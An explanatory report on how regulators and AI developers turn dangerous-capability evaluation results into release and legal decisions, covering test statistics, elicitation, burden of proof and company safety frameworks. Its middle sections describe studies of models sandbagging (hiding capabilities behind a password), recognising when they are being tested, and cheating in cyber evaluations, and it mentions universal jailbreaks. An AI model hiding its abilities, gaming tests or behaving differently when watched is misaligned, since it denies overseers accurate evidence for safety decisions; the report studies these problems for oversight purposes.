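# How regulators turn AI evaluation results into legal and deployment decisions

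## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation tell a decision-maker?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do in a field where that ability could contribute to severe harm. The usual fields are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, and some governments now run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

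Several large developers have published safety frameworks, which state in advance which levels of ability concern them, what tests they will run and what they will do when a model reaches one of those levels. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that legislation such as California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act increasingly requires these documents, so a test that began as a company's internal check can now have legal weight. But a test produces a number or a rating in an artificial setting, and officials want to know what people could do with the model in the real world.

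### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test uses virology questions with text and images, and a computer marks the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model.) Such scores are quick to obtain and easy to compare across models, but harder to connect to anything a person might do in a laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, recalled that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, while it was still unclear whether AI could help a novice do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

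Agent tasks come closer to testing what a model can do in practice. The tester gives the model tools and a goal, then lets it work. One such task, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 on this task. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A decision-maker who saw only the average would not know that the model can sometimes complete the attack. Results also depend on the length of the task. UK AISI found that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude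 Mythos Preview, solved 73% of expert-level exercises in separate hacking skills but finished the full network attack in only three of ten attempts.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge the results. Anthropic had experts develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight that a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, a disagreement that an average would hide. Much of the value of red-teaming lies in the written comments. In this exercise, reviewers recorded order-of-magnitude scaling errors, and figures for yield and dose that turned out to be guesses.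 Anthropic argued that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce specialists behind a novel weapon. In an outside review of the public evidence, MCNAIR concluded that most of Anthropic's case rested on human judgments like these.

An uplift study measures how much a model improves what a person can do compared with other available tools, so it needs a comparison group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

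Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on the outcome they had registered in advance, but so few people finished in either group that the comparison could hardly have detected a moderate one. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (more than double). An official who reads only the headline percentages will be more reassured than the data warrant.

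The result of an evaluation also depends on what the AI is compared with. Hong and colleagues compared AI with internet search. In a small trial, the developer Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. This comparison measures how much help Beam would add when Kimi K3 is already available, so Beam could pass while still giving a novice a great deal of help. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and treats it as one input among several.

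Developers do not run every kind of test on every model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the forum's member companies, sets out a rough order. A developer can begin by comparing the new model with one already judged safe, and may stop testing if the new model is consistently weaker. Otherwise, the developer looks for a bottleneck, a skill the feared attack would fail without, and checks whether the model supplies it. If no bottleneck remains, the developer simulates a long stretch of the attack, as Hong and colleagues did.

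### Capability and safeguards

All of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections around a model stop people from using its dangerous abilities. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and they usually report what they broke and how much effort it took. Anthropic, for example, reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks work across a wide range of harmful requests.

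The two kinds of result are easy to confuse because testers often switch the safeguards off to measure capability. UK AISI and CAISI did so for the American models they compared with Kimi K3, and noted that the public versions have those safeguards on. The American models' scores therefore describe what they could do without safeguards, which is more than an ordinary customer would get. For Kimi K3 this difference was small, at least in hacking, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, so even a good safeguard result would have reassured officials less than the same result for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

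### From a score to a decision

A test leads to a consequence in four steps. The test yields a score. Someone infers from the score a claim about what the model can do beyond the test. Someone compares that claim with a threshold and makes a finding. Then a consequence follows, such as added safeguards, release to a limited group, a report to an authority, or suspension. Company practice often shortens this process. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a workflow in which the developer lists threats, designs proxy tasks for them, tries to get the model to do the tasks, and triggers an action if the model succeeds. They object that this workflow depends on assumptions developers seldom defend: that the list of threats is complete, that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail at the real task, and that the testers brought out the model's best performance.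 They want regulators to make developers publish and justify those assumptions.

Thresholds come in three forms. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer or government requires stronger protections or review. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, that brings a model or its developer under a law. Applying a compute threshold doesn't require an evaluation.

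The difference between capability and risk is easiest to see in arithmetic. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm from one route of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million. Expected harm is $20 million. If an AI model raises the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm becomes $36 million, and the model accounts for $16 million of it. Anterola and colleagues then scale the added harm by how the developer releases the model: downward for vetted users, possibly upward for published weights. A capability threshold ignores most of this. The same model can therefore cross a line that describes an ability while staying under one that describes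 harm. A cyber test informs only an estimate of how far N and P would move, and Anterola and colleagues present their own inputs as illustrative.

### An invented cyber result

Imagine a new model called Heron. Testers run it ten times on a simulated company network, and it takes over the network in four.

Even the score involves judgment. The testers limited how much computing each run could use, and a higher limit might have produced more successes. They also find in the logs that in two of the four successes, Heron used a flaw in the simulation that no real network would have, so they must decide whether the score is four out of ten or two. This is a realistic concern, since UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

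The simulated network, like the one in "The Last Ones", had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An analyst can conclude that Heron can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it a way in, but not that it would fail against a well-defended one, because Heron never faced one. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the general point that success in a test establishes a minimum level of ability, but failure doesn't establish a maximum.

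Now suppose the threshold covers models that can attack "reasonably defended organisations" without human help. Somebody has to decide what "reasonably defended" means and whether the simulation resembles such an organisation. They might find that Heron is over the threshold, or that the evidence is strong enough to conclude it is below, which is called a rule-out. If they cannot tell, they might apply the protections anyway, which is called precautionary activation. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1 on known chemical and biological weapons. It said it was difficult to be fully confident whether the model passed the threshold, and treated it as though it did.

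Heron's developer still has to choose a response, such as blocking requests to write attack code, selling the model only to vetted security firms, or withholding it. The choice depends on whether the blocks work (which a safeguard evaluation would test), whether criminals can already download an equally capable model, and how much defenders would lose without Heron. More testing could resolve a dispute about the two doubtful runs, but someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept for the defenders' benefit.

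Amazon used the results of one such evaluation to change a pre-release model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 527 non-experts drafted plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had been drafted with it. Under the main rule, which the researchers set beforehand, an improvement counted as material if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale. Only the radiological plans met that rule. Amazon then added training data and content filters to address that weakness and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

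Fixing the rule in advance made an unwelcome result harder to explain away, but choosing the rule still involved discretion. Gupta and colleagues also recorded how often the model's instruction reached expert level, and on that measure the model passed the preset mark in all four fields. If that measure alone had been the trigger, the rule would have called for action on all four.

Other consequences include restricting who can use a model and suspending it entirely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains* (2026) mentions that government directives had led to the withdrawal of earlier models in the same family.

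### Who tests, and who can act

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also relied on outside specialists. SecureBio helped build virology tests, Dyno Therapeutics worked on tests of biological sequence design, and METR examined the model's ability to automate AI research. Outside specialists can influence a decision but have no authority to impose one. A developer can delay or restrict its own model, and where a law requires a safety framework, how it handles the results may become a legal matter.

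UK AISI tests models through voluntary collaborations with companies, and its findings are not legally binding. CAISI also tests models and reports its findings, but other parts of the US government impose any legal consequences. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, can tell a company that it needs a licence for a specified export. The National Security Agency decides under Executive Order 14409 whether a model exceeds a classified threshold of cyber capability. The EU links testing and enforcement more closely. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models and also enforces the AI Act's rules on them, so its own evaluation can become the basis for legal action against a developer.

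## How much can a score prove, and how sure must a regulator be?

Before acting on a test result, a regulator must decide how far to trust it. A score may understate or overstate what the model could do outside the test, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured several causes of these errors. Some doubt always remains, so the regulator also needs a rule for acting under uncertainty.

### What a run of failures shows

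Suppose a model attempts a simulated cyberattack 20 times and fails every time. Its observed success rate is zero, but a model that really succeeds 5% of the time would also fail 20 times in a row in about 36% of such tests. To see which success rates the result makes implausible, find the rate p at which 20 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

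From this 95% upper bound, a regulator can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 14%, which is much weaker than concluding that the model can't do the task. A bound below 10% requires 29 failures in a row. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the general formula for the number of failures needed, which is log(0.05) / log(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the success rate the tester wants to exclude.

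The usual error bar doesn't help when a model never succeeds. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass rate s over n questions as √(s(1 − s)/n). This formula works for large tests, but it equals zero when s is zero, so a report that relied on it would show 0% with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations, which are based on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

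Low success rates matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. So a model that fails all 20 attempts in a test could still give an attacker who keeps trying a better than even chance of success.

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the next. Tests often break this assumption. Suppose the testers wrote four scenarios and ran each one five times. If the scenario entirely determines the outcome, the 20 attempts contain only four independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 14% to 53%. Real tests usually fall between this extreme and full independence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction that divides the number of attempts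 by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of related tasks and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of attempts is about 29% of the actual number. Miller found that, in a real reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence. In another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

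Dependence between attempts also changes the attacker's odds. If the model always succeeds against one network in 20 and never against the others, its average success rate is still 5%, but retrying the same network doesn't improve an attacker's chances.

A related mistake is to treat performance on the test's own questions as performance on the whole class of questions they represent. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. When NIST analysed 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on a science test but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is usually what matters to an official, because criminals can ask a model questions that aren't on the test.

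The same arithmetic applies to tests of safeguards. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is larger than many such tests. Kaur calculates that if a model answers none of the 520 requests harmfully, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or 5,700 per million similar requests. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on the test 59% of the time.

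### How hard the testers tried

An upper bound applies only under the conditions of the test. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. When elicitation is weak, a capable model can score low. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

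Much of the recent evidence concerns computing budgets. Testers usually limit how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) a model can use per attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by UK AISI, raised those limits on seven benchmarks and let models submit answers repeatedly, with five runs per task. Increasing the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on a set of hard mathematics problems by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, an increase from 64,000 to 5 million tokens raised scores by 11.9 points. The gains varied widely between models. Larger budgets added only about 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and one of the software benchmarks.

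Hacking is among the fields where the token budget matters most. McFadyen and colleagues drew on UK AISI's results for 71 short hacking exercises, and all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), UK AISI and the security company Irregular reported that about 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10, which a criminal could easily afford. UK AISI gave the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% to 30% with a larger budget, enough to move it across a threshold.

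The token budget also affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. UK AISI measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and its estimate for a model is the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. According to *More compute, more capability* (2026), the best models' estimate on hacking tasks rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget increases from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million.

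In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), however, doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely helped one model on a hacking benchmark. UK AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, which may explain some of the difference. A doubling is also a small increase by comparison. If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

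Generous testing can also overstate what a user would get. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, and most scores fell when they counted only the first or last one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. A hacker often finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while a novice growing a virus may not know for weeks. A score based on many attempts with instant feedback is therefore a better guide to the hacker's chances than to the novice's.

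### Familiar questions and exhausted tests

A model may also score well because the test or its answers were in its training data. The model can then recall what it should be working out, and the score overstates its ability on new problems. In July 2026 NIST launched a testing programme built on datasets that developers cannot see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Looking up answers during a test has a similar effect. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, draft CAISI guidance treats internet access as an especially consequential choice for this reason. But a real attacker would have the internet, so a test without it may understate what the model could do in practice.

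Tests also become too easy. The longest task in UK AISI's set of short hacking exercises would take a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time, even with a small budget. The statistical estimate of their upper limit became very uncertain because no task was hard enough to show where their performance would drop. A regulator can learn from a near-perfect score that a model has passed a threshold, but not how far past it the model is.

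### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the difference. Each model classified 746 records of model activity, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large American developers did better than its predecessors.

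This experiment measured whether models could recognize tests when asked. It didn't establish whether they do so unprompted during ordinary work, or whether it changes their behavior. Researchers can look for internal signs of test recognition instead. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements that found such signs in about 26% of problems from a well-known software benchmark and 16% of a test involving destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

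The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was being tested, and in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on what models did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which the effect varied in size and direction between models. A regulator therefore can't apply a standard correction to the score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment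 (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the test.

For dangerous capabilities, the main worry is sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect it. One team trained five models. Two performed below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team, which didn't know which models were sandbagging, had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones.

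The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It still classified only two of the five correctly, but it found that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. The same training sometimes improved the normal models too, so it was a poor way to identify sandbagging. Removing sandbagging is more valuable to a regulator than identifying it, since the threshold concerns what the model can do and not why it failed. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model locked with a password may be easier to restore than one that developed the behaviour another way. Both of their sandbagging models also came from the same base model.

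### What outside testers can conclude

Outside testers can use that remedy only if the developer lets them train the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access and what each makes possible.

With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs. Charnock and colleagues would also let testers at this level see the model's written reasoning, use a version without safety training and turn off the filters. Testers can then show that a dangerous ability is present, and can often tell a refusal from an inability. But when the model fails to show the ability, they can give only basic assurance that it is absent, because the result depends heavily on which prompts they tried.

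Grey-box access also lets testers train the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers. If the model still fails after training on examples of the task, the failure is much better evidence that it lacks the ability. White-box access lets testers search the model's internal workings for hidden abilities and signs of sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues found that no outside evaluator had yet tried this on a closed commercial model. They thought developers could already offer grey-box access safely. Deeper access could leak trade secrets or details that would help attackers, and they proposed managing that risk with secure interfaces and legal agreements.

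Testers who can try only the public version after release are in the weakest position, because the model's safeguards may hide its abilities and harm may have begun before testing ends.

Time also limits what testers can conclude. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run existing tests but have little chance to build new ones or investigate a strange result.

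During longer testing, the developer may keep changing the model. UK AISI received two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The first version it evaluated completed one of two simulated network attacks, and McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer version was the first model to complete both. An official who applied the first result to the newer version would have underestimated it. A finding should therefore identify the exact version tested, and someone should check whether later changes are large enough to require a new test.

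### Can a test show that a capability is absent?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing a test doesn't put an upper limit on a model's ability, because testers see the model only under the prompts, tools and budgets they try. A model that fails under these may succeed under others, and testers have no known way to tell when they have found the best ones.

Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older model that exploited 5% of a common type of software flaw in one benchmark. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Treating the first result as a limit would have understated the model's ability by a factor of 20.

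One reply is that testers only need to outdo the attackers. If testers with special access can't make the model help with an attack, criminals with less access probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by people, though they think current testing falls well short of that standard. The reply also depends on keeping the model's weights secure, since a thief could retrain the model as freely as the testers can. It is much less reassuring about a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human has managed to bring out.

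Kaur's work suggests another reply, that proof is too high a bar and a regulator needs a probability instead. The value of a clean result depends on how differently dangerous and safe models would perform. Suppose a red-team exercise would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the exercise fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If it would also succeed against 85% of safe models, a failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

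To know the 90% figure, testers need a positive control, a model already known to have the ability, to check that their method works. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the method succeeds on them. Even with a good method, ruling out rare harms takes many tests. Kaur calculates that if the harm rate to be excluded is one in 100 and half that rate is acceptable, it takes 915 clean results to cut the odds of elevated risk by a factor of 100. If the rate to be excluded is one in 10,000, it takes about 92,000.

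Training the model on the dangerous task partly answers the objection, and Taylor and colleagues' results are encouraging. But testers can train a model only on tasks for which they have examples, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, and nobody can demonstrate an attack that no human has thought of.

The argument refutes the claim that testing can prove a capability is absent. It is weaker against the claim that a well-tested model is unlikely to be above a given threshold, especially one for misuse by people with limited resources. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a similar position. It accepts a model's inability as grounds for deployment below a capability threshold, provided the testers have tried hard enough to elicit the capability. Evidence that a capability is present also needs some care, since testers have to rule out memorised answers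 and cheating.

### When safeguards are worth their cost

Suppose safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of L if the model is above the threshold. Let p be the probability that it is. Without safeguards, the expected loss is p × L. With them, the cost is C whatever the truth turns out to be. Safeguards therefore pay when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

If C is 1 and L is 20, safeguards are worth requiring once the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 5%. If the safeguards would prevent only half the loss, that figure rises to 10%. An official following this rule should therefore sometimes require safeguards for a model that is very probably below the threshold.

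C includes both the developer's expenses and the losses when safeguards block legitimate researchers and defenders. L is harder to estimate, but the expected-harm calculation that Anterola and colleagues propose at least makes the assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them.

Test results change p, the probability that a model is above the threshold. Suppose officials begin with even odds that it is, and that a model above the threshold would succeed in 10% of attempts while a model below it never would. A model above the threshold would then fail 20 times in a row with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. After 20 failures, the probability that the model is above the threshold is 0.12 / (1 + 0.12), or about 11%. That is more than 5%, so safeguards are still worthwhile. After 29 failures, the probability falls to 4.5%, and they no longer are.

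The starting probability matters as much as the test. If officials had started at 10%, perhaps because the model closely resembles an older one known to be safe, 20 failures would have lowered the probability to 1.3%. They could then have waived safeguards based on the same test result.

Poor elicitation does more damage. Suppose the odds are again even that the model is above the threshold, but there is a 20% chance that the testing method suits the model so badly that every attempt would fail even if it were. The probability that the model is above the threshold then can't fall below 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%, however many failures the testers record. In this example, more attempts would never justify removing the safeguards, but better tools, deeper access or a positive control might.

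### Who has to prove it

The cost rule assumes that an official can weigh the evidence freely. Laws often instead give one side the burden of proof, which means that side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. They also set a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be. The table applies three rules to the same invented model, with C = 1, L = 20 and even starting odds. Under one rule, the government must show that the model is more likely than not to be above the threshold. Under another, the developer must show that the probability of the model being above the threshold is below 1%.

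| Test result | Probability above threshold | Expected loss without safeguards | Cost rule (5%) | Government must show over 50% | Developer must show under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 100% | 20 | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| 20 failures | 11% | 2.2 | Safeguards | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 29 failures | 4.5% | 0.9 | No safeguards | No safeguards | Safeguards |
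| 44 failures | 0.96% | 0.2 | No safeguards | No safeguards | No safeguards |

If the government has the burden of proof, it can't meet it after 20 failures, so the public bears an expected loss of 2.2 to avoid a cost of 1. If the developer has the burden, it can't meet it after 29 failures, so it bears a cost of 1 to prevent an expected loss of 0.9. Both rules lead to mistakes, but in this example the developer's burden never wastes more than 1, while the government's can leave an expected loss of almost 10 in place when the probability is just under 50%. That difference comes from the assumption that L is 20 times C. If L were only twice C, the cost rule would also require a probability above 50%, and the government's burden would always give the right answer.

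The burden of proof also affects how much testing takes place. A developer that must show its model is safe has a reason to pay for 44 attempts instead of 20. If the government has the burden, the developer may prefer not to know whether the model is safe, and officials may lack the access to find out for themselves. When a model recognises that it is being tested and the evaluator declines to reach a conclusion, the outcome depends only on who has the burden.

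Several proposals put the burden of proof on developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes the safety case, a structured argument by the developer that its product stays within a risk limit set by the regulator. Barnett and Thiergart go further in *Declare and Justify*. They would halt development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions behind the tests hold "with very high probability". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports acting before harm occurs, on the grounds that some possible harms are too severe to correct afterwards. Companies sometimes accept a similar burden voluntarily through precautionary activation.

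A demanding standard may be impossible to meet. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that a model couldn't carry out serious cyberattacks. They found this difficult, although the attempt helped to improve the argument. If a law depends on the difference between 1% and 5%, and experts can't defend that difference, whoever chooses the assumptions will in practice make the decision.

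Critics of precaution also object that it gives up the benefits of new technology without properly comparing them with the harms avoided. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) replies that this comparison can favour precaution, because a failure in one system may spread to connected systems. In the terms used above, such spread raises L and lowers the probability at which safeguards are justified. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence that failures would spread in the case at hand.

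The burden of proof needn't be the same for every measure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that rules restricting how companies deploy a model require carefully weighing benefits and drawbacks, while a duty to register a large model with the government has little downside. A regulator could demand registration on weak evidence, since a mistake would only create some paperwork. It could require much stronger evidence before blocking a release, which might keep a useful model from the people who defend networks.

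## How do AI companies decide that a model has crossed a threshold?

Companies usually decide whether a model has crossed a threshold before any official does. They also set the threshold and choose the safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each rewritten the safety framework they use for these decisions.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and has two threshold levels. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical level could open new routes. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

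| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biological threshold | The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | High: the model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
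| A cyber threshold | None | Critical: the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Tests | Not fixed in advance | Automated tests and expert assessments | Early-warning tests, with an alert level set below the threshold |
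| Who makes the finding | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance councils |
| What follows | Protections at least as strong as the current ones, and a published risk analysis | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A response plan, and an approved safety case before general release |
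| Room to change the rule | The board approves changes after consulting an independent trust | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model | Google may adjust its measures, and has said they may depend on what other developers do |

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. None covers hacking, which is surprising because much of the company's recent caution has concerned it. Anthropic's restrictions on who can use the Mythos models for hacking therefore don't follow from any threshold in this policy.

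The biological thresholds look similar, but they all depend on words such as "significantly" or "meaningfully". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two officials could read the wording correctly and still disagree about whether the mixed results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory study amount to meaningful help. The commentary also criticizes the High threshold for hacking because it requires a model to automate attacks, when a model could make human attackers much more effective well before it could replace them.

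Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more exact. It is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance at twice the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year. Doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, a gain of about 81-fold.

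Even so, Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026 and admits that making it workable has been difficult. The July revision covered a case where AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it down, and the overall pace of progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count as crossing the threshold, because it wouldn't imply that progress was about to accelerate.

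At all three companies, the company's own staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, the final word on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a model passes the automated research threshold and the public report omits important information. The trust can also request one at any time.

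### How the promises have changed

Anthropic promised in its first policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, the company could still deploy a model only if the model was sufficiently far below the thresholds or had the required safeguards.

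In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that rule. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the company that paused would lose influence over safety. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

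The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a model that passes the automated research threshold, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant rivals have strong protections and its own are weaker. The policy doesn't require a delay in the more likely case, where several companies are close together and some of them are careless. Officials can therefore no longer assume that Anthropic will stop if a model crosses a threshold and its safeguards fall short.

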